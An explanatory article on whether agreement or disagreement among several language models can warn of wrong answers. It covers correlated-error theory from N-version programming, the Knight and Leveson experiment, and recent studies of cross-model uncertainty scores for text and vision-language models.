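When a question has two options, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. With four options, they may choose different wrong answers, and the agent then sees a disagreement. How often they agree on a wrong answer therefore depends on how often both are wrong and how often their wrong answers match in those cases.

Take two models, each with error rate e, and let q be the share of questions on which both are wrong. To find how often both are right, subtract each model's errors from 1 and add q back, because the subtraction counts those questions twice. Both are therefore right on 1 − 2e + q of the questions. If m is the share of joint errors on which the wrong answers match, the models agree on a wrong answer on q × m of the questions, and

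P(right, if the models agree) = (1 − 2e + q) / (1 − 2e + q + qm)

Suppose again that each model is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and the three wrong options are equally likely, then q = 0.04 and m = 1/3. When the two models agree, their answer is right with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.0133) = 98.0%. The table shows how this probability changes when q and m are varied, first one at a time and then together.

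| Both models wrong (q) | Wrong answers match (m) | Agreed answer right | One model's errors hidden by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | One third of the time | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| 4% | Always | 94.1% | 20% |
| 12% | One third of the time | 94.7% | 20% |
| 12% | Always | 85.7% | 60% |

Tripling either quantity leaves the same share of errors hidden. The agreed answer is slightly more reliable when q is tripled, because if two models of fixed accuracy are wrong together more often, they must also be right together more often.

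In practice, q and m are likely to rise together. If the models behave like a single model on half of these four-option questions, any wrong answer they give on that half is the same. Then q is 0.12, m is about 0.89, and an agreed answer is right 87.1% of the time. A study that reports only how often wrong answers match can't show how far to trust agreement, because the models might rarely be wrong together.

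Open questions have far more possible wrong answers, so two models that guess at random will rarely match. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence, unless something leads both models to the same mistake. For example, a model that gets the year the United States entered the Second World War wrong is more likely to answer 1942 than 1847.

### Why hard questions create shared errors

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago when trying to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 but was used mostly in safety-critical work, partly because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made programs much cheaper to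 write, and people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again.

The argument for the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even when the teams have no contact. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might do the job and considered θ(x), the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², just as independence predicts. But users supply many different inputs, so the overall probability is an average:

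P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, whereas independence would give 0.25. A tail on the first coin makes the 0.6 condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the second coin more likely, even though neither coin affects the other.

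The effect is much larger when a few questions are very hard. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, and each of three models is wrong on 5% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Their errors are independent within each group, and each model's overall accuracy is again 80%.

- All three are right: 0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.2³ = 0.6875
- All three are wrong: 0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1025
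- A unanimous answer is right: 0.6875 / 0.79 = 87.0%
- Unanimity hides 0.1025 / 0.2 = 51% of any one model's errors

These figures are almost the same as when the models behaved as a single model on half the questions, although here they share only which questions they find hard. Separate training therefore can't guarantee independent errors, because even models with no training data in common could struggle with the same ambiguous clause or blurred photograph.

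The example also shows why it is hard to satisfy both assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, that the models are independent and that each is right more often than wrong. The models are independent within each group of questions, but on the hard questions they are wrong more often than right. They are right more often than wrong over all the questions together, but then they are no longer independent. The Stanford entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and argues that real decisions almost never satisfy both assumptions at once.

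Adding models therefore improves accuracy only up to a point. In this example, an enormous panel would get nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, so its majority would be right 80% of the time. That is no better than one model and worse than three, which reach 81.5%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for language models. If a common random factor has any influence on their errors, the panel's error rate stays above zero no matter how many models are added.

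### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed teams to use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one team and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two methods have difficulty with the same inputs:

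P(both fail) = (average of θ for method A) × (average of θ for method B) + covariance of the two

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. Suppose half the questions are about law and half about arithmetic. Model A is wrong on 35% of the law questions and 5% of the arithmetic questions, and model B has the reverse rates, so each is wrong on 20% overall. Both are wrong on 0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75% of the questions, less than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. If B had the same error rates as A, both would be wrong on 6.25%.

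This is the best theoretical argument for a heterogeneous panel, but it depends on the models having different weaknesses, and choosing models from different developers does not ensure that. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application and concluded that engineers must measure the dependence. They add that a second method that fails on different inputs can still be a poor choice if it fails often enough. A panel's owner therefore has to weigh each model's accuracy against how much its errors differ from the other models' errors.

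### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. The students could consult any reference books but were asked not to discuss the project with each other.

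Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a single set might have filtered out faults the programs shared. Twenty-seven programs passed, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The researchers ran them all on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference or crash counted as a failure.

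The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. That result was 100 standard deviations from the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

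Having programmers at two universities did not prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which affected more than one program, and some of these came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as at zero. Two programs with this fault failed on 231 and 37 inputs, and the 37 were all among the 231. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

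The published counts imply that 16,461 inputs caused at least one of the 27 programs to fail, and that 92% of those inputs caused only one to fail. Comparing the programs' answers would have exposed nearly all of these failures. Littlewood and colleagues note that majority systems built from three of the programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were worse than some of the single programs. Engineers who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected a much larger improvement.

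Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, they caution that the experiment covered one fairly short program and that the result may not extend to others. The experiment also measured only how often programs failed on the same input, which corresponds to q in the earlier formula. Two programs that failed together could have produced different wrong results, so the count of 1,255 does not show how often the wrong outputs matched.

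### What disagreement and agreement prove

If a question has one right answer and two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. This is true however accurate the models are and however correlated their errors. The disagreement does not show which model is wrong, but a system with a safe fallback may not need to know. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold, leaving backup procedures to keep the aircraft safe. In a Swedish railway system, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

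Agreement gives no comparable guarantee. If two models are each right 80% of the time, the answers they agree on could be right 100% of the time if the models are never wrong together, or only 80% if they always give the same answer. These are averages over all questions, and the figure can be far lower for one type of question. On the hard questions in the earlier example, a unanimous answer from three models is right only 0.008 / 0.520 = 1.5% of the time. The agent's log would show three matching answers, just as it would for an easy question.

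To learn how much agreement proves, the agent's owner needs to estimate how often the models share errors by checking their agreed answers against answers known to be correct from another source. Two early experiments on N-version programming lacked this check. An output counted as correct whenever both versions produced it, so the experiments could not have found a shared error. The same problem can arise with language models. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark because some of its reference answers came from agreement between models in the same families as the judges under test.

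The check can require a lot of data. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, the letting agency would have to check about 460 unanimous replies and find no mistakes before it could be 99% confident that at most 1 in 100 is wrong. Those replies would have to answer a fair sample of the letters tenants send. If a developer then updated one of the models, the cautious course would be to restart the count.

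## Experiments with text: disagreement as a warning of error

When models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but an agent still has to decide whether to send a particular answer. Researchers therefore give several models questions with known answers, score how much the models disagree, and check whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. Some researchers compare the models' written answers. Others give one model's answer to a second model and measure how low a probability the second model assigns to it.

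### Comparing answers by meaning

Hamidieh and colleagues score one model at a time. They collect n answers from that model, r₁ to rₙ, and n answers from each of m other models. A function s measures how similar two answers are, from 1 for the same meaning down to about 0 for unrelated ones. The three scores are:

- Aleatoric uncertainty: AU = 1 − (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, rⱼ)
- Total uncertainty: TU = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, rⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)
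- Epistemic uncertainty: EU = TU − AU

Here rⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is answer j from the other model i. AU is the average difference among the model's own answers, and TU is the average difference between its answers and the other models' answers. EU is the extra difference that comes from comparing the model with the others.

Suppose the letting agency's agent asks three models, twice each, how much notice the tenant must give, and that s is 1 if two answers give the same number of days and 0 otherwise. The table shows the scores for model A.

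| Model A | Model B | Model C | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 30, 60 | 60, 60 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30, 60 | 30, 60 | 60, 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When model A answers 30 days both times, only comparing it with B and C gives a reason to doubt that answer. When A's answers vary, they already show the uncertainty, and the other models add nothing. If all three overlook the amendment, every score is zero. EU can also be negative. If A answered 30 twice and 60 once while B and C always answered 30, A's AU would be 0.44 but its TU only 0.33, because the other models agree with its usual answer.

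If a system collects only one answer per model, as the systems of Bandara and colleagues do, AU is always 0 because the formula compares each model's answer with itself. TU still works, so such a system could use it to score disagreement without extra calls.

Real answers are sentences, so the experiments need a better similarity measure s. Hamidieh and colleagues used a small model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, and measured how closely two lists point in the same direction. This measure could understate some differences, since "You must give 30 days' notice" and "You must give 60 days' notice" differ only in the number. On a set of trivia questions, they also tried a model that judges whether one answer logically implies the other. TU ranked errors better with the second measure for all five models they tested, and for Mistral the AUROC rose from 0.815 to 0.885.

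### Results for five small models

The main experiment used open models from five developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training): Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each took a turn as the model under test on the first 100 prompts of ten tasks. Hamidieh and colleagues calculated AU from ten answers by one model and TU from two answers by each of the five, so both used ten answers.

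A larger model, Llama-3-70B, marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Its marks matched GPT-4o's in 98 of 100 cases, and the researchers disagreed with fewer than 6% of its marks in a sample they checked by hand.

The table gives the average AUROC for six of the tasks. The number of wrong answers varies by model.

| Task | Wrong answers per 100 | AU: one model, ten answers | TU: five models, two answers each |
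|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 29–42 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 3–7 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 3–9 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 35–50 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31–65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 20–35 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

TU did better on average on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. The gains on CoQA and WMT16 look almost as large but depend on very few errors. Qwen's score on CoQA, for example, comes from ranking three wrong answers against 97 right ones. The paper also contains a second set of WMT16 averages, 0.32 for AU and 0.38 for TU, which contradicts its results for the individual models.

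TU did worse than AU in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task. The biggest drops were for Llama, from 0.73 to 0.63 on GSM8K and from 0.81 to 0.71 on NQ-open, a set of real search queries. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that TU can do worse for strong models because less reliable models disagree with their correct answers.

Even the gain on HotpotQA improves decisions only modestly. The five models answered about 63% of its questions correctly. If each model declines the 20% of questions with the highest AU, its accuracy on the rest averages 66%. Using TU instead raises that average to 69%. A perfect uncertainty score would raise it to 79%, because the model would have got every declined question wrong. Comparing models therefore doubles the accuracy gained by declining, but most of the errors remain.

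Taking more answers from the same model did not work as well as comparing answers from different models. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from Mistral gave an AUROC of 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87. Real differences between the models also seem to matter. When the researchers replaced the other models with copies of the tested model with random noise added, the gains were smaller and less regular.

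### One right answer or many

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement tended to be more useful on tasks where the models had similar strengths, contrary to what one might expect. For each task, they measured redundancy, the overlap between the sets of questions that two models answer correctly. If two models each get 60 questions right and 40 of those are the same, 80 questions have at least one right answer, and the redundancy is 40/80 = 0.5. The correlation between a task's redundancy and the AUROC of EU was +0.72, though this figure is rough because there were so few tasks (p = 0.03).

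According to the researchers, how well disagreement warns of error depends on how often the models disagree with correct answers. If the models usually answer the same questions correctly, a correct answer gets little disagreement, and a high disagreement score probably means an error. If each model answers different questions correctly, the others contradict its correct answers, so right and wrong answers both score high. In terms of the formula for agreement between two models, disagreement works best on a task where the models are right together and, when both are wrong, rarely choose the same wrong answer.

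Tasks with many valid answers cause the same trouble. XSum asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article, and two good summaries can mention different facts. On XSum, EU alone had an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The score does better on factual questions and translation, where good answers tend to resemble each other. It would therefore be a much less useful warning for an agent that writes podcast scripts than for one that looks up notice periods.

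### Reading another model's answer

In Gorbett and Jana's method, one model, the generator, writes an answer, and a second model, the verifier, reads it instead of writing its own. Reading takes less computation than writing. A model that writes must do a round of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), because each token depends on the ones before it. When the text already exists, the model can process all of it in one round, called a forward pass. This pass gives the probability the verifier assigns to each token in the answer.

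The first score, cross-model perplexity, measures how surprising the verifier finds the answer. For an answer of T tokens, it is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the verifier's probability for token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the verifier gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and CMP is 10. If it gives both 0.8, CMP is 1.25.

The second score, cross-model entropy, measures how unsure the verifier is at each position, whatever the generator wrote there:

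CME = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy of the verifier's probabilities over all the tokens that could come next.

The difference matters when the generator is confidently wrong. Suppose it answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the year is one token. A verifier that gives 1941 a probability of 96% and four other years, including 1942, 1% each produces a CMP of 100 but a CME of only 0.22. A verifier that gives 25% to each of four years, including 1942, produces a CMP of 4 and a CME of 1.39. A system that used only CME would therefore miss the confident contradiction in the first case, because CME measures how unsure the verifier is and not whether it disagrees with the answer.

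Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, CMP averaged an AUROC of 0.727 across 15 pairs of models. The entropy of the generator's own probabilities, which needs no second model, averaged 0.595. CMP's advantage was much smaller on GSM8K, where it scored 0.623 against 0.584 for entropy.

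On TriviaQA, the best measure depended on whether the models received a passage containing the answer. With the passage, CME averaged 0.743, the generator's own entropy 0.732 and CMP 0.656. Without it, the generator's own entropy was best at 0.779, followed by CMP at 0.750 and CME at 0.738. Many of the errors on these questions seem to come from missing knowledge that the generator's own entropy already reflects, so the second model adds less.

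The worst case was Mistral with Qwen as its verifier on the version with passages. CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that a verifier can't expose the generator's errors if it has the same gaps. But CME used the same forward pass and reached 0.766, so Qwen's probabilities did help to identify errors. Perplexity calculated from Mistral's own probabilities did even worse than CMP, at 0.30. The wording of the answers may be part of the problem, since Gorbett and Jana note that CMP can penalise a correct answer for using a phrase to which the verifier gives a low probability.

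It is also unclear how accurate the verifier has to be. On MMLU, the gap in accuracy between verifier and generator made no measurable difference, and the best result (0.896) came from two models of the same size, OLMo and Qwen. On TriviaQA with passages, CMP worked better when the verifier was clearly more accurate than the generator. The study did not include a verifier less accurate than its generator, which is the situation an agent faces when it already uses the best model available.

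### Asking the second model to answer

The verifier could also answer the question itself, and the system could then check whether the two answers match. Gorbett and Jana tried this as a baseline. The next table gives averages for the pairs in which the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator. It also includes semantic entropy, which draws ten answers from the generator, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

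| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Do the two answers match? | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

The simple match is best in every column except TriviaQA without passages, where repeated answers from one model do slightly better. The simple match has its largest lead in mathematics. Two models can write different solutions that end in the same number, so the probabilities of individual words are a poor guide to whether the result is right.

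Two answers either match or differ, so the AUROC of matching is the average of two rates: how often the models differ when the generator is wrong, and how often they match when it is right. If the models never gave the same wrong answer and the verifier matched 80% of the generator's right answers, the AUROC would be 0.90.

The figure of 0.898 therefore depends heavily on strong verifiers. When Qwen-7B, which solved 90% of the GSM8K problems, checked a Llama model that solved 37%, the score was 0.985. A verifier this accurate is close to an answer key. When Llama-3-8B, which solved 61%, checked Mistral, which solved 54%, the score was 0.815, slightly below the 0.828 from resampling Mistral alone.

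Judging an answer and producing one may also test different kinds of knowledge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. All eight models learned to judge whether a statement of the fact was correct before they could supply the fact themselves. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real data such as old basketball scores. A verifier might therefore recognise a mistake on a question it couldn't answer.

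When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training data, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A verifier that only reads an outdated answer might therefore accept it, whereas generating its own answer would have exposed the difference. These tests asked the models for a verdict and did not measure token probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about CMP. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct gave an AUROC of just 0.518 on MMLU.

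### Choosing the team

The results so far concern the answer of one chosen model. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, instead put the answers of a whole team into one pool. They group the answers by meaning, take the largest group as the final answer, and score the doubt as

consortium entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the pool with meaning c. It is zero when every answer agrees. If four models give ten answers each and one model differs from the other three every time, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56.

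Pooling the answers hides whether the models differ from one another or each model's own answers vary. The entropy is 0.69 when two models always answer 30 days and two always answer 60, but it is also 0.69 when all four models give each answer half the time. Hamidieh and colleagues' scores would distinguish these cases.

Till and colleagues used 15 models, the largest with 141 billion parameters, and 11 tasks that tested reasoning and knowledge. They gave each team of models a budget of about 40 answers per question and compared the team with each of its members using the whole budget alone. The strictest comparison was with the team's best member, though a user would often not know in advance which member that was.

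The benefit depended heavily on which models were in the team. The table shows how many teams had a higher AUROC than their best member.

| Teams | Beat the best member | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and evenly matched | 92% | +1.8% |
| Strong | 81% | +1.2% |
| Evenly matched | 68% | +0.9% |
| Random | 8% | −4.0% |

Even the well-chosen teams did little better than their best member, though they beat their median member by 5.6%. The percentages also overstate the amount of evidence, because the hundreds of teams were drawn from the same 15 models and share many members.

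Random teams do badly because a weak model often disagrees with a correct answer, which raises the entropy even though no warning is needed. One team of weaker models had an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.690 for its best member, but the team's answers with very low entropy were more reliable than that member's. The team might still be the better choice for an agent that acts only on near-unanimous answers.

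To choose strong and evenly matched models, the researchers first gave all 15 a separate test of 1,000 questions with known answers. Choosing models sensibly therefore requires an answer key, even though computing the scores doesn't, and the key may need to cover the same subject as the task. Till and colleagues expect a single model to work better when the task is narrow and the user knows which model is best at it.

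### Should a model that seems sure get a second opinion?

Running a second model on every question takes more computation, so Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, developed a rule for consulting it only when the first model is uncertain. They first tested whether better analysis of one model's repeated answers could make a second model unnecessary. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a neural network to predict errors from the similarities among ten answers. Existing scores already came close to this estimate. The estimated limit rose when the network also received comparisons with a second model's answers.

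A weighted average of two simple scores came close to this higher limit. One is the average difference among the first model's answers, and the other is the average difference between its answers and the second model's. These are AU and TU with a single comparison model, so the weighted average

(1 − λ) × AU + λ × TU

is the same as AU + λ × EU. The two research groups thus arrived at nearly the same measure. They differ over when to use it.

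Xue and colleagues' rule has three steps:

1. Draw ten answers from the first model and calculate how much they differ.
2. If they differ very little, accept the answer. If they differ a great deal, flag it as a likely error.
3. In between, draw ten answers from the second model and accept the first model's answer only if the two sets are similar enough.

The researchers tested 20 pairings of five models on three sets of factual questions. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, consulting it raised the AUROC by at most 0.07 to 0.10 on average. The rule achieved 95% of that gain when it sent 72% to 87% of the questions to the second model, and 70% of the gain when it sent 40% to 49%.

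Hamidieh and colleagues object that the rule relies on the first model where its errors are hardest to see. They divided answers into thirds by AU and found that EU separated right from wrong answers best in the lowest third. Even among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, the wrong ones had clearly higher EU than the right ones.

Xue and colleagues' paper contains an example of the problem. They asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The correct answer is Chris Rea. Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks in nine of its ten answers, while Mixtral, a weaker model, named Chris Rea all ten times. The difference among Llama's answers was 0.183, and the difference between the two models was 0.922. If the threshold for accepting an answer were 0.2, the agent would name Elkie Brooks without consulting Mixtral.

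Inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong, which is a reason to check them. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions consistently, with 10% errors, and the other 300 inconsistently, with 50% errors. An inconsistent answer is five times as likely to be wrong, but the agent already has reason to doubt it. Only a second opinion could warn the agent about the 70 consistent errors, so checking consistent answers is worth more than the error rates suggest.

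The rule can accommodate this view if the threshold for accepting an answer is set to zero. Nearly every consistent answer then goes to the second model, and only the most inconsistent ones skip it. Xue and colleagues set the thresholds using a few hundred questions with known answers, and an agent's owner could do the same while giving extra weight to confident errors. Neither group compared the two policies at equal cost, so the size of the difference is unknown.

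Another option is to treat full consistency as a separate case. When all the repeated answers have the same meaning, their semantic entropy is zero and gives no further information about the risk. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) pass these cases to a trained classifier that uses the probabilities of the individual tokens. This needs no second model. But token probabilities can also miss an error the model makes confidently every time, and none of the methods Pawar and colleagues tested was best in every test.

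### What the comparisons cost

An agent that already sends each question to several models can compare their answers at almost no extra cost. For an agent that uses one model, the methods vary widely in cost and in the access they need.

| Method | Work per question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AU or semantic entropy | Ten answers from one model | Text only |
| TU | One or two answers from each of five models | Text only |
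| Consortium entropy | About 40 answers across the team | Text only |
| Two-stage rule | Ten answers, then ten more from a second model for some questions | Text, plus known answers to set thresholds |
| Matching answers | One answer from each of two models | Text only |
| CMP or CME | One answer and one forward pass | The verifier's token probabilities |

CMP and CME require a verifier whose probabilities the agent can see, though the generator can be a closed model. An agent may be unable to use these measures, because many commercial services return only the text of an answer.

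TU needs no more answers than resampling does, but loading five models takes time. In Hamidieh and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, ten answers from one model took 244 seconds on a single graphics processor, and two answers from each of five models took 392. With one processor per model, the five models took about 78 seconds, but five processors would presumably have sped up the single model too.

For commercial models, price per answer matters more. A team can cost less than its most expensive member because cheaper models give some of the answers. In an example from Till and colleagues, the team was cheaper and better at ranking errors than its strongest member with the same number of answers.

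The second model's size also matters. Xue and colleagues estimate that checking every answer from a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds ten times the original computation, while checking the larger model with the smaller one adds only a tenth. A weaker verifier still helped in their experiments, but the AUROC began to fall again when the rule sent it too many of Llama-3-70B's answers.

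### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Gorbett and Jana tested no model above 8 billion parameters, Hamidieh and colleagues mainly used models of 7 to 9 billion, and the larger models in the other two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Comparing answers could work better or worse with stronger models. Till and colleagues found that stronger teams gained more reliably, perhaps because a strong model repeats its mistakes more consistently, so resampling catches fewer of them. But strong models may also share more mistakes with each other, which would leave less disagreement to detect.

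Hamidieh and colleagues ran one test on commercial models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing. Both models are now well behind the best available.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing disagreement as a warning of error on 2026 models. Its panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved a problem once, and Liu measured confidence as the share of models that gave the most common answer. Liu mainly studied how to choose the right answer, but the published figures also show how often the models all made the same error. On GSM8K, the panel's answer was wrong on 2.7% of the problems, and on 1.4% every model gave the same wrong answer, so a disagreement score could not have flagged about half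 of the errors. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, about a quarter of the errors were unanimous. On two sets of competition problems, none were.

These shares may not carry over to other set-ups. The panel got only 37% of the questions right on GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question. Such models usually score far higher, so something in the experiment, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered their scores.

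Liu also found that when the compared models were equally accurate, agreement among one model's repeated answers could predict whether an answer was right better than agreement across models, even though the panel's answers were right more often. An agent might therefore use the panel to choose an answer and repeated samples to judge how far to trust it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) likewise found that methods combining several signals did well under most conditions.

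A single model's own confidence, the alternative to a panel, has also become a better warning of error. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 recent models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on MMLU. Eight Anthropic models had an average AUROC of 0.777, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had 0.793 and 0.800, and GPT-5.4 had 0.649. On the same benchmark, Gorbett and Jana's small models reached 0.727 only with a second model. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but some recent models' stated confidence may already warn of error about as well as the cross-model scores did for small models. A second model would have to improve on that to be worth running, and none of these experiments measured whether it does.

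## Experiments with images and documents

Suppose the tenant sends photographs of her agreement and its amendment instead of the text. One vision-language model misreads the 60 in the amendment as 30. Another reads it correctly but still uses the figure in the agreement, which the amendment replaces. Both answer 30 days, and a third model answers 60. The answers alone don't show that the first model needed a sharper photograph and the second needed to reason more carefully.

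### Seeing and reasoning

To separate these two kinds of error, *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on physics and geometry problems with diagrams, then replaced each diagram with a description written by a person. A model that fails with the diagram but succeeds with the description probably misread the diagram. With descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed, while the other four models solved only 7% to 19% of theirs. In geometry, all five solved between 33% and 58% of the problems they had failed. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model can change its answer when asked again. Even so, two models that both fail on a physics diagram may well fail for different reasons.

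A model can also detect something in an image correctly and then fail to use it in its answer. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *See, Think, Use* with two extra prompts. The first has the model draw a box around every instance of the object in question, which tests its perception. The second replaces the image with a correct description, which tests its reasoning. If the model passes both tests but still answers wrongly from the image, it has not used what it detected.

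One test of this used pictures of familiar things with an altered number of parts, such as a pig with an extra leg. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, answered only 4% and 8% of the questions correctly. Failures to see accounted for 69% of all Qwen3-VL's answers and 89% of InternVL3.5's. In another 27% of its answers, Qwen3-VL drew the right number of boxes but then gave a different number.

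Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. On questions about small objects in large images, processing the image in more detail raised Qwen's accuracy from 59% to 83%, while step-by-step reasoning resulted in 58%. On geometry problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 73%, while more detail added only two points. An agent that responds to every disagreement by asking for longer reasoning will often waste effort.

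However, boxes are an imperfect test of what a model sees in an image. On the small-object questions, InternVL placed its boxes correctly only 0.5% of the time, but it answered 53% of the questions correctly with the image and 35% without it, so it must have used more of the image than its boxes show.

### SCoOP: pooling answers to multiple-choice questions

Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2026), in *SCoOP*, do not try to separate these causes. Their method, Semantic-Consistent Opinion Pooling, combines several vision-language models' answers to a multiple-choice question into one answer and one uncertainty score:

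1. Ask each model the question ten times and record the share of its answers that go to each option. For model k, these shares form the distribution pₖ.
2. Calculate the entropy Hₖ of each distribution.
3. Give each model the weight wₖ = (1/Hₖ) / Σⱼ (1/Hⱼ), so that consistent models count for more.
4. Add up the weighted distributions, p = Σₖ wₖpₖ, and choose the option with the largest share.
5. Divide the entropy of p by the highest value possible for that number of options. The result is the system uncertainty, from 0 to 1.

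The paper's worked example has five options and, for simplicity, three answers per model. The first model answers A, D and D, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. The second model answers B, C and D, which gives 1.58 bits. The models' weights are 0.63 and 0.37, so option D wins with 0.63 × 2/3 + 0.37 × 1/3 = 0.54. The pooled entropy is 1.69 bits out of a possible 2.32, so the system uncertainty is 1.69/2.32 = 0.73.

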